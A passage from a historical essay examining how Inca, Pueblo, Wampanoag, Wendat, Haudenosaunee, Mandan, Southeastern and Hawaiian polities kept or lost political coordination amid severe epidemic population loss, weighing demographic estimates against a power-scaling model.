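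The uprising still failed. The Spaniards recaptured the fortress within weeks, their horsemen won most fights on open ground, and many of Manco's soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant. Native allies fought for the Spaniards in both cities. When a Spanish army returned from Chile in the spring of 1537, Manco gave up the siege and retreated to Vilcabamba, a region of steep forested valleys north-west of Cuzco.

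Manco and three of his sons ruled an independent state there for thirty-five years. It handled succession better than the empire had at its height. In 1544 Spanish fugitives whom Manco had sheltered stabbed him to death. His heir, Sayri Túpac, was a child, so regents governed in his name. When Sayri Túpac accepted a Spanish pension and left in 1557, his half-brother Titu Cusi took over. Titu Cusi sent raiding parties against Spanish settlements, negotiated a treaty in 1566, and dictated his own history of the conquest. He had also survived smallpox. A Spaniard who saw him in 1565, quoted by McCaa and colleagues, described a man of about forty with smallpox marks on his face. After Titu Cusi died in 1571, another brother, Túpac Amaru, succeeded him.

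Viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army into Vilcabamba in 1572. It took the capital, chased Túpac Amaru into the forest and brought him to Cuzco for execution. The Inca state there had lasted until then partly because it was hard to reach and because the Spaniards were busy fighting one another in the 1540s. It held only a fraction of the empire's land and people, so its survival is little evidence of whether a ruler could have kept the whole empire together. It does show that the Inca could keep replacing their leaders and acting together through forty years of heavy population loss.

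### How much of the loss came later

Cook's *Demographic Collapse* (1981) is still the main study of how many people died in Peru. According to Lovell's *Heavy Shadows and Black Night*, Cook used or assessed six methods of estimating the population before the conquest. One, based on how many people the land could feed, gives 6.5 million, but Cook settled on about 9 million for 1520. Spanish counts of taxpayers put the population at about 1.3 million in 1570 and somewhat under 700,000 in 1620. Rosenblat, whose figure for Mexico was also low, thought Peru had only about 2 million people before the conquest.

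The next table uses 670,000 as the population left in 1620. Its last column is based on the assumption that an epidemic in the 1520s killed 30 to 50 percent of the population, the range Cook gave in 1999.

| People in 1520 | Loss by 1620 | Share of the loss that came after 1532 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 93 percent | 46–68 percent |
| 6.5 million | 90 percent | 44–67 percent |
| 2 million | 67 percent | 25–55 percent |

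If there was no great epidemic in the 1520s, nearly all of the loss came after 1532. Rosenblat's starting number of 2 million, in the last row, is possible only if the first epidemic killed less than half the population. Had half died before Pizarro arrived, only a million people would have been left, which is fewer than the Spaniards counted in 1570.

These shares overstate how much the early deaths mattered to the survivors, because the first epidemic struck the largest population. On Cook's figures, between 4.5 and 6.3 million people were alive in 1532, and the population then fell by another 85 to 89 percent. Even on the highest estimates, most of the proportional decline to a tenth of the original population was still to come when Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca.

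The losses of the first two decades are the hardest to estimate. The archaeologist R. Alan Covey told CIDRAP that, judging by census data from the 1570s, the population fell by about half in about thirty years. If that held for all of Peru, some 2.6 million people were alive in the early 1540s. A starting population of 9 million would then have had to fall by 71 percent in about twenty years through epidemics, civil war, conquest and Manco's uprising. That is possible, but it is also a reason to suspect that 9 million is too high.

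Cook lists eight major epidemics between 1524 and 1597, six of which began after 1540. He thinks the series of 1585 to 1591 was among the worst, with smallpox, measles and typhus spreading at once. In Quito 30,000 of 80,000 people reportedly died. The Zaruma mines in Ecuador reportedly had 20,000 workers before the epidemics and 500 afterwards, although some of the missing miners may have left. A better record comes from Aymaya, in what is now Bolivia, where a priest's burial register survives in a later copy. In a normal year of the 1580s the community buried 20 to 30 people. In 1590 it buried 194, slightly more than a tenth of the population, and 147 of them had died of smallpox. One parish can't represent the whole Andes, but its losses were so far below those reported at Zaruma that they are a reason for caution about the round numbers.

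Covey also named forced labour, hunger and Spanish brutality as causes of the decline and as conditions in which epidemics spread. As in Mexico, some of the people missing from the registers had only moved away.

### The kurakas

The Spaniards governed these shrinking communities through the *kurakas*, the hereditary local lords who had served the Inca. In much of the empire, the Inca had ranked them as lords of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 households, much like the hypothetical hierarchy used earlier to work out how random deaths affect a chain of command. When the top layers disappeared, the lower ones kept working. Early Spanish grants often named a kuraka and gave the grantee the labour of the people under him, because the Spaniards had no other way to find or direct them. In Huánuco, in the central highlands, inspectors in 1562 found that many units nominally of 100 households had far fewer,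 but the units still had lords who answered for their tribute.

The Huanca lords of Jauja left the most detailed evidence. They recorded on quipus the food, cloth, porters and soldiers they gave the Spaniards from 1533 onwards, and around 1560 they presented the accounts to a royal court and asked for compensation. They also kept the old Inca storehouses stocked. When a royal army of some 2,000 men stopped at Jauja in the winter of 1547–48, it lived on their maize for seven weeks. This is strong evidence that the valley could still collect resources after fifteen years of war and disease, though it doesn't show revenue per survivor.

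Kurakas could also act together across provinces. When Spanish landholders offered Philip II a large sum to make their grants of native labour permanent, a group of kurakas promised around 1560 to pay him 100,000 ducats more than whatever the landholders bid if he abolished the grants. To do this they had to hold meetings, agree on terms and send representatives to Spain. By then, on Cook's figures, Peru had probably lost more than three-quarters of its people.

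But the kurakas, like the Mexican communities that went to court, depended on a foreign king for relief, and they could no longer raise an army to enforce their terms. In the 1570s Toledo moved more than a million people into new towns with Spanish-style councils, partly to weaken the old lords. He also made the kurakas send about 13,500 men a year to the silver mines at Potosí. When people died or fled, the quotas often stayed the same, and a lord who could not fill his had to hire substitutes or face prison. According to Cook, some local chiefs in Colombia made a similar complaint in 1594, after the smallpox of 1588, telling officials that the few survivors were still paying tribute set for a much larger population.

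## North American peoples: similar epidemics, different political outcomes

In Mexico and Peru, most of the communities that shrank to a tenth of their size were under Spanish rule at the time, and the colonial state kept their neighbours from attacking them. Many North American peoples lost as large a share while they still had their own leaders and fought their own wars. Some had rivals who went through the same epidemic, and others had rivals who escaped it, so we can compare how each side fared. The figures below are rough because hardly anyone counted these peoples before the loss.

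| People | Population loss | Tempo | Main rival's loss | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblos | 60–70 percent overall, 87 percent among the Jemez | about 80 years | Spaniards: slight, but there were few of them | expelled the Spaniards in 1680, later divided, reconquered by 1696 |
| Wampanoag | a third to 90 percent | 3–6 years | Narragansett: slight until 1633 | submitted to the Narragansett, then allied with the English, defeated in 1676 |
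| Wendat | 50–60 percent | 6 years | Haudenosaunee: about half | dispersed in 1649 |
| Haudenosaunee | about half | about 10 years | Wendat: half or more | expanded |
| Mandan | about 93 percent | 3 months | Sioux: much smaller | merged with the Hidatsa |
| Catawba | about 90 percent | about 80 years | colonists: growing fast | kept a small reservation |

### The Pueblos and the revolt of 1680

The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico were farmers who lived in compact, self-governing towns, also called pueblos. They spoke half a dozen languages, and nobody ruled them all. *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* estimates from the size of ruined villages that the Jemez lost 87 percent of their people. Other Pueblos lost less. Pecos had a little under 2,000 people in the sixteenth century, according to a National Park Service table, and roughly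 700 in the 1690s. Estimates for all the Pueblos around 1600 range from about 40,000 to 60,000 or more, and perhaps 17,000 people were left in 1680.

The number of towns fell about as steeply. In *Conquest and Catastrophe*, Barrett counts 81 pueblos along the Rio Grande in 1600 and 31 in 1680. Just over half of the original towns emptied in the 1630s alone. A town could empty because its people had moved to a mission, so the number of towns is only an indirect measure of population.

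The Pueblos were more dangerous to the Spaniards in 1680 than in 1600, despite having lost well over half their people, which suggests that their power did not depend mainly on numbers. Juan de Oñate founded the colony in 1598 with 129 soldiers. When the town of Acoma killed twelve of his men, seventy soldiers stormed it, and no other town came to its aid. In 1680, the Pueblos drove out some 2,400 colonists and their servants.

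Pueblo witnesses named Po'pay, a religious man from the town of San Juan, as the leader. In 1675 the Spanish governor had arrested 47 Pueblo medicine men for sorcery, hanged three and flogged the rest. Pueblo leaders marched in force to the capital, Santa Fe, and made him release the survivors, including Po'pay. Po'pay then moved to Taos, in the far north, and spent the next five years gathering support.

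In August 1680 runners carried knotted cords from town to town. Each town's leaders untied one knot every morning, and on the day they reached the last, they were to kill the priests and colonists nearby and then march on Santa Fe. On 9 August the Spaniards caught two runners, Catua and Omtua, so the leaders began the rising a day early. The more distant Hopi towns did not hear of the change and kept to the original date.

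This plan needed very little coordination once the cords had gone out. Nobody had to read, and towns without a common language could count the same knots. Every town had its own leaders, who already knew where the local Spaniards lived. The Pueblos needed only a common date and enough trust that the other towns would act on it, though they might not have been able to organise an army with several layers of officers.

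Some of that trust came from fear. According to *Kiva, Cross, and Crown*, John Kessell's history of Pecos, a Tano man named Pedro García escaped the rebels and joined the retreating Spaniards. He told them that the northern towns had threatened to annihilate any pueblo that refused to join the revolt. He also said that people were tired of working for the colonists and friars when they needed the time for their own fields. An old man from another town said he had heard people express resentment of the ban on their religion since he was a boy.

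Colonial rule had also given the towns something in common. Liebmann and Preucel (2007), in *The Archaeology of the Pueblo Revolt and the Formation of the Modern Pueblo World*, point out that the Spaniards had grouped many different peoples together as "Pueblos" to govern them. Po'pay used that shared category to unite them against the Spaniards. Many Pueblos had also learned some Spanish, so the six language groups could talk to one another.

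The rebels' coordination was far from perfect. One faction at Pecos warned the Spaniards well before the revolt, while another joined it. On 13 August more than 500 men from Pecos and the towns south of Santa Fe attacked the capital before the northerners had arrived. The Spaniards fought them for most of the day and had just driven them off when hundreds of Tewa, Taos and Picuris men appeared on the other side of the town. The rebels then cut off the water supply. After about a week the Spaniards broke out on horseback, killing over 300 people by their own count, and on 21 August a thousand refugees set off for El Paso. Another 1,500 had already started south from the lower valley. The Penn Museum puts the dead at 401 colonists and 21 missionaries.

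On the joint-action test, the Pueblos did better in 1680 than at any time since the Spaniards came. The scaling formula would need a negative exponent to describe a group that coordinated better as its population fell. Population was not the only thing that had changed in eighty years of contact, since some Pueblos now had horses and guns and all of them knew the colonists' weaknesses. But losing 60 or 70 percent of their people had evidently not destroyed their ability to act together.

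### How Pueblo unity failed

Po'pay toured the towns after the victory and ordered people to burn the churches, give up Spanish names and leave the wives they had married in church. He lost the leadership within about a year, but the alliance survived. When the Spanish governor, Antonio de Otermín, returned in the winter of 1681, his scouts found hundreds of warriors on a fortified mesa near Cochiti and thought they recognised men from nine peoples. Their leader, Alonso Catiti, talked tearfully of peace while he sent for more men. The Spaniards realised what he was doing and retreated.

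The Jemez had lost the largest share of their people but could still organise the building of new villages. Liebmann and Preucel studied villages that the Jemez and their Keres neighbours built on high mesas in the early 1680s. Three of them have almost the same plan, with two plazas and a block of rooms between, and the way the walls join shows that whole communities planned and built them together. Survivors from different towns often shared a village. People from three towns moved to Kotyiti, and Jemez people lived alongside people from Santo Domingo at Boletsakwa. Farther west, the Zuni left several villages and built a single new one on top of a mesa. This merging, called coalescence, gave small groups enough people to defend a wall.

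By 1689 the Spaniards had heard that Pecos, the Keres, the Jemez and Taos were in "unceasing war" with the Tewa, Picuris and probably the Tano. Liebmann and Preucel doubt that the sides were so clearly divided. Tewa pottery rose from 0.1 percent of the pottery at Jemez sites before the revolt to 5.8 percent in the villages of the revolt years. The share of glazed pottery made along the Rio Grande rose from 2.8 to 13 percent. People do not usually trade so much with an enemy. But the villages were in use for years, so pottery that arrived in 1682, for example, would not show that the groups were at peace in 1688.

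When a new governor, Diego de Vargas, arrived in 1692 with about sixty soldiers, he was able to exploit the divisions. Luis Tupatú, who had succeeded Po'pay in the north, made peace with him, named Pecos as an enemy and marched there with him. The people of Pecos had fled. According to the National Park Service history, their old men wanted to negotiate, but the young men had stopped them. Vargas waited four days, freed his prisoners and went away, leaving the houses and maize untouched. Three weeks later, the people of Pecos welcomed him with arches of evergreen branches.

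Some towns resisted Vargas. The Penn Museum objects to the phrase "bloodless reconquest" because he had to fight major campaigns against three groups of mesa strongholds in 1694. A second revolt in 1696 took him six months to put down. According to the National Park Service, San Felipe, Santa Ana, Zia and most people of Tesuque sided with him, and warriors from Pecos fought in almost every campaign. By 1700 fewer than twenty pueblos remained along the upper Rio Grande (H-Net review of Barrett's book, 2003), partly because so many people had fled or gathered into fewer towns.

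Population loss explains this breakdown poorly, because most of the loss came before 1680 and the alliance was strongest just afterwards. Kessell instead argues that the Pueblos had no tradition of acting as one political body, and that once the Spaniards had gone, old quarrels mattered more than a common enemy. The new alliance between towns failed, but the towns themselves went on choosing sides, making war and negotiating. The revolt also won lasting concessions. The Spaniards who returned no longer granted colonists the right to tribute from the Pueblos, and the friars interfered less with Pueblo religion.

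### The Wampanoag and a rival that escaped the epidemic

The epidemic of 1616 to 1619 in New England changed the balance of power between the Wampanoag, on the coast of what is now south-eastern Massachusetts, and the Narragansett, across the bay to their west. It killed huge numbers of Wampanoag but seems to have largely spared the Narragansett.

*New Hypothesis for Cause of Epidemic among Native Americans, New England, 1616–1619* (Marr and Cathey, 2010) reports that estimates of the deaths range from a third to 90 percent of the local population, and that none rests on reliable counts. One village, Patuxet, may have had 2,000 people and was empty by 1620. Contemporary and later writers disagree about whether the disease reached 15 miles inland or 50 to 60. Nobody knows what the disease was. Marr and Cathey suggest leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from water, soil and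 food contaminated by rats, which would have come off European ships. Leptospirosis rarely passes from person to person, so if they are right, it would be easier to understand why the epidemic stopped short of the Narragansett, whom they do not discuss.

The balance of power changed quickly. Old men told Daniel Gookin, a colonial official who wrote in 1674, that the Wampanoag could once raise about 3,000 warriors and the Narragansett about 5,000. If the Wampanoag lost 90 percent and the Narragansett almost nobody, the Narragansett advantage in warriors grew from less than two to one to about seventeen to one. The Wampanoag leader Ousamequin, better known by his title Massasoit, gave up land at the head of the bay and acknowledged the Narragansett as his superiors. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, later reported Ousamequin's explanation that the Narragansett had never beaten him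 in war, but a plague had swept away his people and forced him to yield.

Outnumbered seventeen to one, the Wampanoag would be expected to submit even if every survivor obeyed Ousamequin perfectly. Barnett might take their submission as support, since an epidemic had subdued them without a battle, but a high exponent would be needed to explain it only if the deaths were near the low estimate. A loss of a third would have left 2,000 warriors, and with that many Ousamequin should have been able to hold out.

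Ousamequin soon found a way to make up for his losses by allying with the English colonists who had settled on the site of Patuxet in December 1620. About half of them died that winter. In March 1621 he came to their settlement, Plymouth, with sixty armed men and made a treaty under which each side would help the other if attacked. Plymouth had some fifty people that spring, many of them sick, so Marr and Cathey's claim that the survivors of the epidemic had little capacity to resist the settlers seems doubtful for that time. Ousamequin had more use for the colonists as allies against the Narragansett.

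Ousamequin's subordinates were less sure about the treaty. That summer a local leader named Corbitant challenged it, and Plymouth sent armed men to support Ousamequin. Nine leaders then signed a declaration of loyalty to the English king. So Ousamequin's authority over neighbouring communities had weakened somewhat, and he was using foreigners to restore it. He still kept his position for about forty years. When he died, around 1660, his son Wamsutta succeeded him, followed in 1662 by another son, Metacom, whom the English called King Philip.

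In June 1675 Metacom's people went to war with Plymouth. The Nipmuc and other inland peoples joined them, and so did the Narragansett after colonial troops attacked their main fort that December. The allies struck about half of New England's roughly ninety towns and destroyed a dozen, but they lost the war. The colonists outnumbered all the native people of the region by perhaps three to one, and Mohegan and Pequot warriors fought on the English side. Mohawks from the west attacked Metacom's winter camp. He was dead by August 1676, and the colonists sold many of the survivors into slavery.

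The war came more than fifty years after the epidemic, so it is a poor measure of the epidemic's effects. The Narragansett escaped the epidemic of 1616 to 1619, although smallpox reportedly killed 700 of them in 1633. They still lost their independence in the same war as the Wampanoag. The steady flow of English immigrants affected the outcome more than the difference in the two peoples' early losses.

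### The Wendat and the Haudenosaunee

The Wendat, whom the French called Huron, were a confederacy of farming towns near Georgian Bay in what is now Ontario. Their enemies, the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a league of five nations across what is now upstate New York. The two peoples spoke related languages, lived in similar longhouses and grew the same crops. They were already fighting each other before either had much contact with Europeans. Both then lost about half their people to epidemics within a few years, which makes them as close to a controlled comparison as the period offers.

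Most of the evidence on the Wendat comes from French Jesuit missionaries. Epidemics struck in 1634, 1636–37 and 1639–40, the last of them smallpox. A Jesuit census of 1639–40 found about 12,000 people among the Wendat and their neighbours the Petun. The archaeologist Gary Warrick estimates that the two peoples had numbered around 30,000, a loss of 60 percent. The historian Bruce Trigger put the Wendat loss at about half.

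The figures for the Haudenosaunee depend more on archaeology. A Dutch traveller who visited the Mohawk, the easternmost nation, in the winter of 1634 found fresh graves and a leader living outside his town because so many had died of smallpox. The archaeologist Dean Snow estimates that this epidemic reduced the Mohawk from about 7,700 to 2,800. The western nations probably lost fewer people at first, and a common estimate is that the league as a whole had lost half its people by the 1640s.

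The Haudenosaunee destroyed the Wendat, although the ratio of power between them should have hardly changed if both had the same scaling exponent. In July 1648 a Haudenosaunee force took one of the largest Wendat towns and killed or captured some 700 people. That autumn about a thousand Mohawk and Seneca men set out. They spent the winter hunting in the forest north of the Wendat country, then attacked at dawn in March 1649 and overran two towns in a day. The Wendat counter-attacked and inflicted heavy losses, and the invaders withdrew, but within two weeks the Wendat had abandoned fifteen of their own towns. Thousands fled to an island in the bay, where most starved the following winter. About 300 went to Quebec with the Jesuits.

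The Haudenosaunee had lost half their people but could still organise a winter campaign by two nations several hundred kilometres from home. It is harder to explain why the Wendat could not recover from that campaign.

Firearms partly explain why the Haudenosaunee defeated the Wendat. Dutch traders sold guns fairly freely to the Mohawk, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, and a Jesuit captive among them counted nearly 300 guns in 1643. The French sold guns only to Wendat who had converted to Christianity, so the Wendat had far fewer. But the attackers took the first town in 1649 by climbing in while people slept, which they could have done without guns. The guns probably mattered more in the years before, when Haudenosaunee raiders made it dangerous to travel to Quebec or even to work in the fields.

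Religion divided the Wendat as well. By the late 1640s a sizeable minority had become Christian, and many converts refused to take part in the feasts and rituals that held their communities together. In 1648 several leaders who wanted to break with the French arranged the murder of a young Frenchman who worked for the Jesuits. The confederacy's council argued for days, then decided to keep the alliance and pay the French a large compensation. Eight years after the last great epidemic, the council could still settle a bitter dispute and collect the payment.

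The Iroquois league was also divided by religion. In the 1670s, so many Mohawk converts moved to a mission near Montreal that its population came to rival that of the Mohawk homeland, yet the league survived. Religious conflict may have made the Wendat slower to agree on peace or a common defence, but it can't fully explain their defeat.

Adoption probably made the largest difference over time. The Haudenosaunee had long gone to war partly to replace their dead. They killed some captives and gave others to bereaved families, who renamed them and expected them to live as relatives. As more of their people died, they took more captives. Daniel Richter's *The Ordeal of the Longhouse* (1992) treats this need for captives as a main reason for the wars of these decades. After 1649 the Haudenosaunee broke up the Petun, the Neutral and the Erie in turn and absorbed many of the survivors. One entire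 Wendat group settled among the Seneca and kept its own town there. In 1660 a Jesuit estimated that the league had about 2,200 fighting men, of whom barely 1,200 were Iroquois by birth.

Taking in captives makes a small advantage grow. Suppose two peoples have 10,000 members each and one takes and keeps 2,000 from the other. It now has 12,000 against 8,000, which makes its next raid easier. The Wendat also adopted outsiders, including some 600 refugees in 1638 from the Wenro, a smaller people to the south. But they gained far fewer people this way than their enemies did, because they were losing the war.

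On this evidence, the epidemics did not decide which confederacy won, but they made the wars more destructive by raising the value of captives. Once the Haudenosaunee were stronger, the Wendat had little chance to catch up. Both confederacies seem to have kept the ability to coordinate when half their people died. The Wendat lost it within weeks in 1649, after the Haudenosaunee had taken their towns and they could no longer feed themselves.

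### The Mandan in 1837

Unlike the losses above, the Mandan's was both sudden and close to 90 percent. The Mandan were farmers and traders on the upper Missouri River, in what is now North Dakota. In 1750 they lived in about nine large villages. Earlier smallpox epidemics, especially that of 1780–81, had already reduced them to two villages with about 2,000 people before the sudden loss.

In 1837 an American Fur Company steamboat brought smallpox up the Missouri. The federal government had begun to vaccinate native people a few years earlier, but the Secretary of War had refused to send doctors as far upstream as the Mandan. The disease broke out in July, and the most plausible count is that 138 Mandan were alive by October, a loss of 93 percent. Some accounts give only 23 or 27 survivors, but these may leave out women and children, since the trader Francis Chardon, who was there, described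 his 23 as young and old men.

The Mandan had leaders, clans and ceremonies made for a people many times larger, and nearly all the people who filled those roles died in one summer. Four Bears, their best-known war leader, lost his wife and children and called for revenge on the whites before he died on 30 July, but no attack followed. The survivors scattered to the Arikara and the Hidatsa, neighbouring farming peoples who had each lost around half of their people. In 1838 the Arikara moved into the main Mandan village.

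The Mandan case supports Barnett's view better than any case so far. The Mandan stopped governing themselves as a separate people without being conquered, and the deaths alone were enough. But a proportional loss of power predicts much the same outcome. The remaining 138 people included perhaps 35 men of fighting age, too few to guard a village wall day and night, and the Sioux who raided the river villages numbered many thousands. Sioux bands lived in scattered camps and lost far fewer people, and some of them had been vaccinated. Under a scaling exponent of 1, the Mandan would have kept 7 percent of their power, too little to stay independent beside such a neighbour. Losing nine-tenths of its people may leave a village too small to function, even though an empire would still be a state after the same proportional loss.

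The survivors' next actions are harder to reconcile with a lasting collapse of coordination. Around 1845 they and the Hidatsa built a new fortified settlement, Like-a-Fishhook Village, farther up the river. The Mandan kept their own quarter there, with a central plaza, and continued to hold the Okipa, an elaborate four-day ceremony. In 1851 Mandan representatives signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which recognised a territory for the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara. The Arikara joined the settlement in 1862. The Hidatsa leader Crow Flies High left with his followers in 1870 after a dispute with the chiefs, but the three peoples still form one nation, with 17,492 enrolled members at the end of 2024.

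The Mandan case therefore fits a threshold better than a gradual loss of power. Below a certain size, a people could no longer defend itself alone, and it made sense to join another. That threshold depended on the enemy as much as on the share of people lost. We can learn little about the offices and provinces of an empire from a people of 2,000.

The rest of the northern Plains offers a rough check. Territory there passed to the peoples who had lost the smallest share of their people. The epidemic killed about two-thirds of the Blackfoot, half of the Assiniboine and a third of the Crow. Farther north, the Hudson's Bay Company, a British trading firm, had vaccine at its posts and used it widely because it relied on hunters for furs. The Plains Cree and the Saulteaux benefited most from the vaccine and moved into land that the Assiniboine and Blackfoot could no longer hold.

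The Blackfoot could still assemble a force and win a battle after two heavy smallpox epidemics in 33 years. In 1870, after the second epidemic, a large party of Cree and Assiniboine attacked them near what is now Lethbridge, Alberta, expecting to find them too weak to fight. The Blackfoot, some of whom had new repeating rifles, killed 200 or more of the attackers.

### Slave raids and the new nations of the Southeast

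The chiefdoms of the American Southeast seem at first to be a better example of societies losing the ability to coordinate. Hernando de Soto's Spanish expedition crossed the region between 1539 and 1543 and met hereditary chiefs who lived on large earthen mounds and collected tribute from many towns. One of the most powerful ruled Coosa, in what is now north-western Georgia, and his influence stretched for several hundred kilometres. By about 1700 nearly all of these chiefdoms had given way to looser alliances of towns, such as the Creek and the Catawba, whose leaders had to persuade people rather than command them.

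A centralised polity might well have a higher scaling exponent than a league of self-sufficient villages, and here the centralised polities disappeared while the leagues grew. But chiefdoms in this region had often risen and fallen before Europeans arrived, and the Savannah River valley had lost most of its towns by about 1450. An explanation therefore has to account for why new chiefdoms usually replaced old ones before 1600 but mostly did not afterwards.

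It is uncertain how much of the decline was due to disease. Many scholars used to assume that de Soto's men started epidemics that emptied the region within decades, but Paul Kelton argues in *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007) that smallpox did not spread through the interior until 1696. Spanish soldiers who reached Coosa in 1560 thought it much poorer than de Soto's men had described. One subject people, the Napochies, had stopped paying tribute, and the chief got the Spaniards to help him make them resume. He could still raise an army, but some of his distant subjects had stopped obeying him. It is not known how many of his people had died by then.

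The slave trade did more obvious damage. From about 1660 the Westo, a northern people armed with guns from Virginia, raided the Southeast for captives to sell to the English. After the English founded Carolina in 1670, its traders armed one people after another to do the same. Alan Gallay estimates in *The Indian Slave Trade* (2002) that the British sold between 24,000 and 51,000 southern Indians by 1715. The historian Peter Wood puts the whole region's native population at about 199,000 in 1685 and 90,000 in 1715. On those figures, the number sold equalled between a fifth and a half of the decline, not counting those who died in the raids.

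Raiding also helped smallpox to spread. Traders and captives carried it between towns, and frightened people crowded behind walls, where it spread easily. Any people that refused to raid risked having no guns when raiders attacked them. Small towns with no neighbours to help them were in the greatest danger, so survivors had a strong reason to join a larger group.

The Creek grew out of this. Their core was a group of towns along the rivers of Alabama and western Georgia, including people whose ancestors had belonged to Coosa. Refugees joined them, sometimes a whole town at a time, and kept their own leaders, council and language. A Creek town that lost its chief could choose another without orders from elsewhere. Because the Creek needed little central authority, they were hard to destroy, but no leader could commit all the towns to a decision. They still managed to exploit the rivalry between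 Britain, France and Spain for decades. Their population grew from perhaps 10,000 early in the eighteenth century to 15,000 or more by the end of it, while most of their neighbours shrank.

Like the Haudenosaunee, the Creeks drew part of their strength from other peoples' losses. Creek warriors were among the most active slave raiders, and in the early 1700s they helped the English destroy the missions of the Apalachee in Florida, carrying off thousands of people.

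The Catawba, in the hills of the Carolinas, began in much the same way but ended up much weaker. An English estimate from 1682 put their population at about 4,600. They took in the remnants of so many small peoples that a trader in 1743 reported more than twenty dialects among them. Smallpox killed about half of them in 1738 and more than half of the rest in 1759, leaving around 500. Together, smallpox, slave raids and wars had reduced their population by close to 90 percent since 1682.

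The Catawba could no longer fight a colony, so their leader, Hagler, offered to supply warriors for South Carolina's wars and protect its frontier in return for a guarantee of their land. A treaty signed in 1763, shortly after enemy raiders killed him, set aside a square of land fifteen miles on each side. The Catawba rented much of it to white farmers and lived partly on the income. They were five hundred people from many different nations who had kept a common leadership. They got most of what they bargained for, although the colony could have taken the land by force at any time.

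## Hawaii and other Pacific islands: government during long population decline

The Catawba kept a common leadership with only 500 people, but they governed just a few towns. Hawaiians lost a similar share of their population over about a century and built a national government while their numbers fell. Rival chiefs ruled the islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. By 1810 the islands had a single king, by 1840 a written constitution, and in 1843 Britain and France recognised the kingdom's independence. The kingdom lasted until 1893.

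### How many people Hawaii lost

Nobody counted the Hawaiians in 1778. Swanson's *A New Estimate of the Hawaiian Population for 1778* (2019) lists estimates from 200,000 to 1 million and adds his own of 683,200. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs' *Estimated Population of the Hawaiian Islands*, which uses the statistician Robert Schmitt's figures, starts from 300,000 and gives 40,622 native Hawaiians in 1890, including people of part-Hawaiian descent. The loss by 1890 is 80 percent from the lowest starting estimate, 86 percent from Schmitt's and 96 percent from the highest.

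Swanson reached his number by running a forecasting method backwards. He measured how much each age group of Hawaiians shrank between the censuses of 1910 and 1920, then assumed that the same rates had applied all the way back to 1770. His results match the censuses from 1850 onwards quite well but look too high for earlier years. They imply about 183,000 people in 1823 and 125,000 in 1836, compared with Schmitt's figures of 135,000 and 108,000. Missionaries may have missed people, but Swanson's method could not have detected a slower early decline, and it even implies that the population was falling by almost 3 percent a year before Cook arrived.

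At the other extreme, the archaeologist Tom Dye used radiocarbon dates to estimate a population of only 110,000 to 150,000. That is hard to believe if 135,000 people were still alive in 1823, after 45 years of new diseases.

The table compares the two series at the main political dates, with estimates for the years between counts.

| Year | Event | Share left, from 300,000 | Share left, from 683,200 |
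|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | One king rules all the islands | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| 1840 | First constitution | 34 percent | 16 percent |
| 1843 | Britain and France recognise the kingdom | 33 percent | 15 percent |
| 1893 | Overthrow of the monarchy | 13 percent | 5 percent |

Both series show a population of about 100,000 in 1843. In either series, the Hawaiians had lost at least two-thirds of their people before they created their constitution, courts and public schools.

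### How the king's authority grew

Hawaiian chiefs had been conquering one another's lands for two centuries before Cook, so a single kingdom might have formed without Europeans. Kamehameha, a chief on the largest island, began his conquests in 1782. *Transforming Hawai‘i* (D’Arcy 2018) examines how he combined coercion with consent, and how much European contact contributed. Kamehameha bought muskets and cannon from visiting ships, and two captured British sailors, John Young and Isaac Davis, helped his men use them. The diseases struck his rivals too, and a chief who controlled a good harbour could become better armed than his rivals even as all their populations fell. By 1795 Kamehameha held every major island except Kauai.

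In 1804 Kamehameha was on Oahu, preparing to invade Kauai, when an epidemic broke out in his army. He survived but lost many of his advisers and called off the invasion. Schmitt's population series falls from 266,000 in 1803 to 154,000 in 1804, a loss of 42 percent in one year. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, estimate only 5,000 to 15,000 deaths, which would be at most 6 percent, and think the disease was dysentery. If Schmitt's figures are right, the kingdom survived a loss comparable to the Aztecs' in 1520, but the lower estimate would make the epidemic a much easier test. In either case Kamehameha kept the islands he already held, and the ruler of Kauai submitted to him by agreement in 1810.

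Trade then gave the kings an income that did not depend directly on the number of farmers. They sold sandalwood to merchants who shipped it to China, and later taxed the whaling ships that stopped for food and repairs. Much of the burden fell on commoners, whom the chiefs sent into the mountains to cut sandalwood while their own fields went untended. Still, a king who taxes ships can raise more money even as his population shrinks, which a ruler who depends on taro and labour cannot easily do.

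American missionaries arrived in 1820, devised an alphabet for Hawaiian and opened schools. Chiefs quickly took up reading and encouraged commoners to learn. Written orders, tax lists and court records allowed fewer officials to govern the same scattered islands. The kingdom also hired foreigners for work that few Hawaiians had trained for. Gerrit Judd, who had come as a missionary doctor, ran the treasury in the 1840s. The constitution of 1840 established an elected lower house and a supreme court, and the kingdom passed a school law the same year.

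The kingdom also managed difficult successions. Kamehameha II and his queen sailed to London to seek an alliance with George IV and died there of measles in 1824, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1824*. His successor was a boy of about ten, and regents governed until he grew up. When Kamehameha V died in 1872 without naming an heir, the legislature elected a new king. That king died a year later, and the legislature elected another.

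### A year of epidemics

The best-documented test of the government's ability to coordinate began in autumn 1848, when measles, whooping cough, dysentery and influenza spread through the islands within a few months. *Death in Hawai'i* (Schmitt and Nordyke, 2001) puts the deaths at about 10,000, more than a tenth of the population. Missionaries reported that in some villages nobody was well enough to prepare food.

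Some later accounts give much higher death tolls. The Hawaiian historian Samuel Kamakau thought measles killed about a third of the people, and *The tragic 1824 journey of the Hawaiian king and queen to London* gives a range of 10 to 33 percent. But Schmitt and Nordyke's estimates of the total population fall by only 10 percent, from 93,500 at the start of 1848 to 84,200 two years later, so the higher death tolls are probably wrong.

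Orders continued to reach the other islands during the epidemics. The king in council appointed 6 December as a day of fasting and prayer on Oahu and told the governors of the other islands to choose their own dates. That order was easy to obey, but the government also registered 7,943 deaths in 1848 and held a census the following January. Illness prevented many of the census-takers from doing their work properly, and the historian Ralph Kuykendall called the results "wholly unreliable". The government held a better census a year later. Officials were also still keeping school registers, which recorded a fall of 3,408 in public school enrolment over the two years.

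The government was also carrying out the largest land reform in Hawaiian history. In early 1848 the king and chiefs had agreed on the Māhele, a division of the land that turned customary rights into private property. A land commission heard thousands of claims during the epidemics and for several years afterwards.

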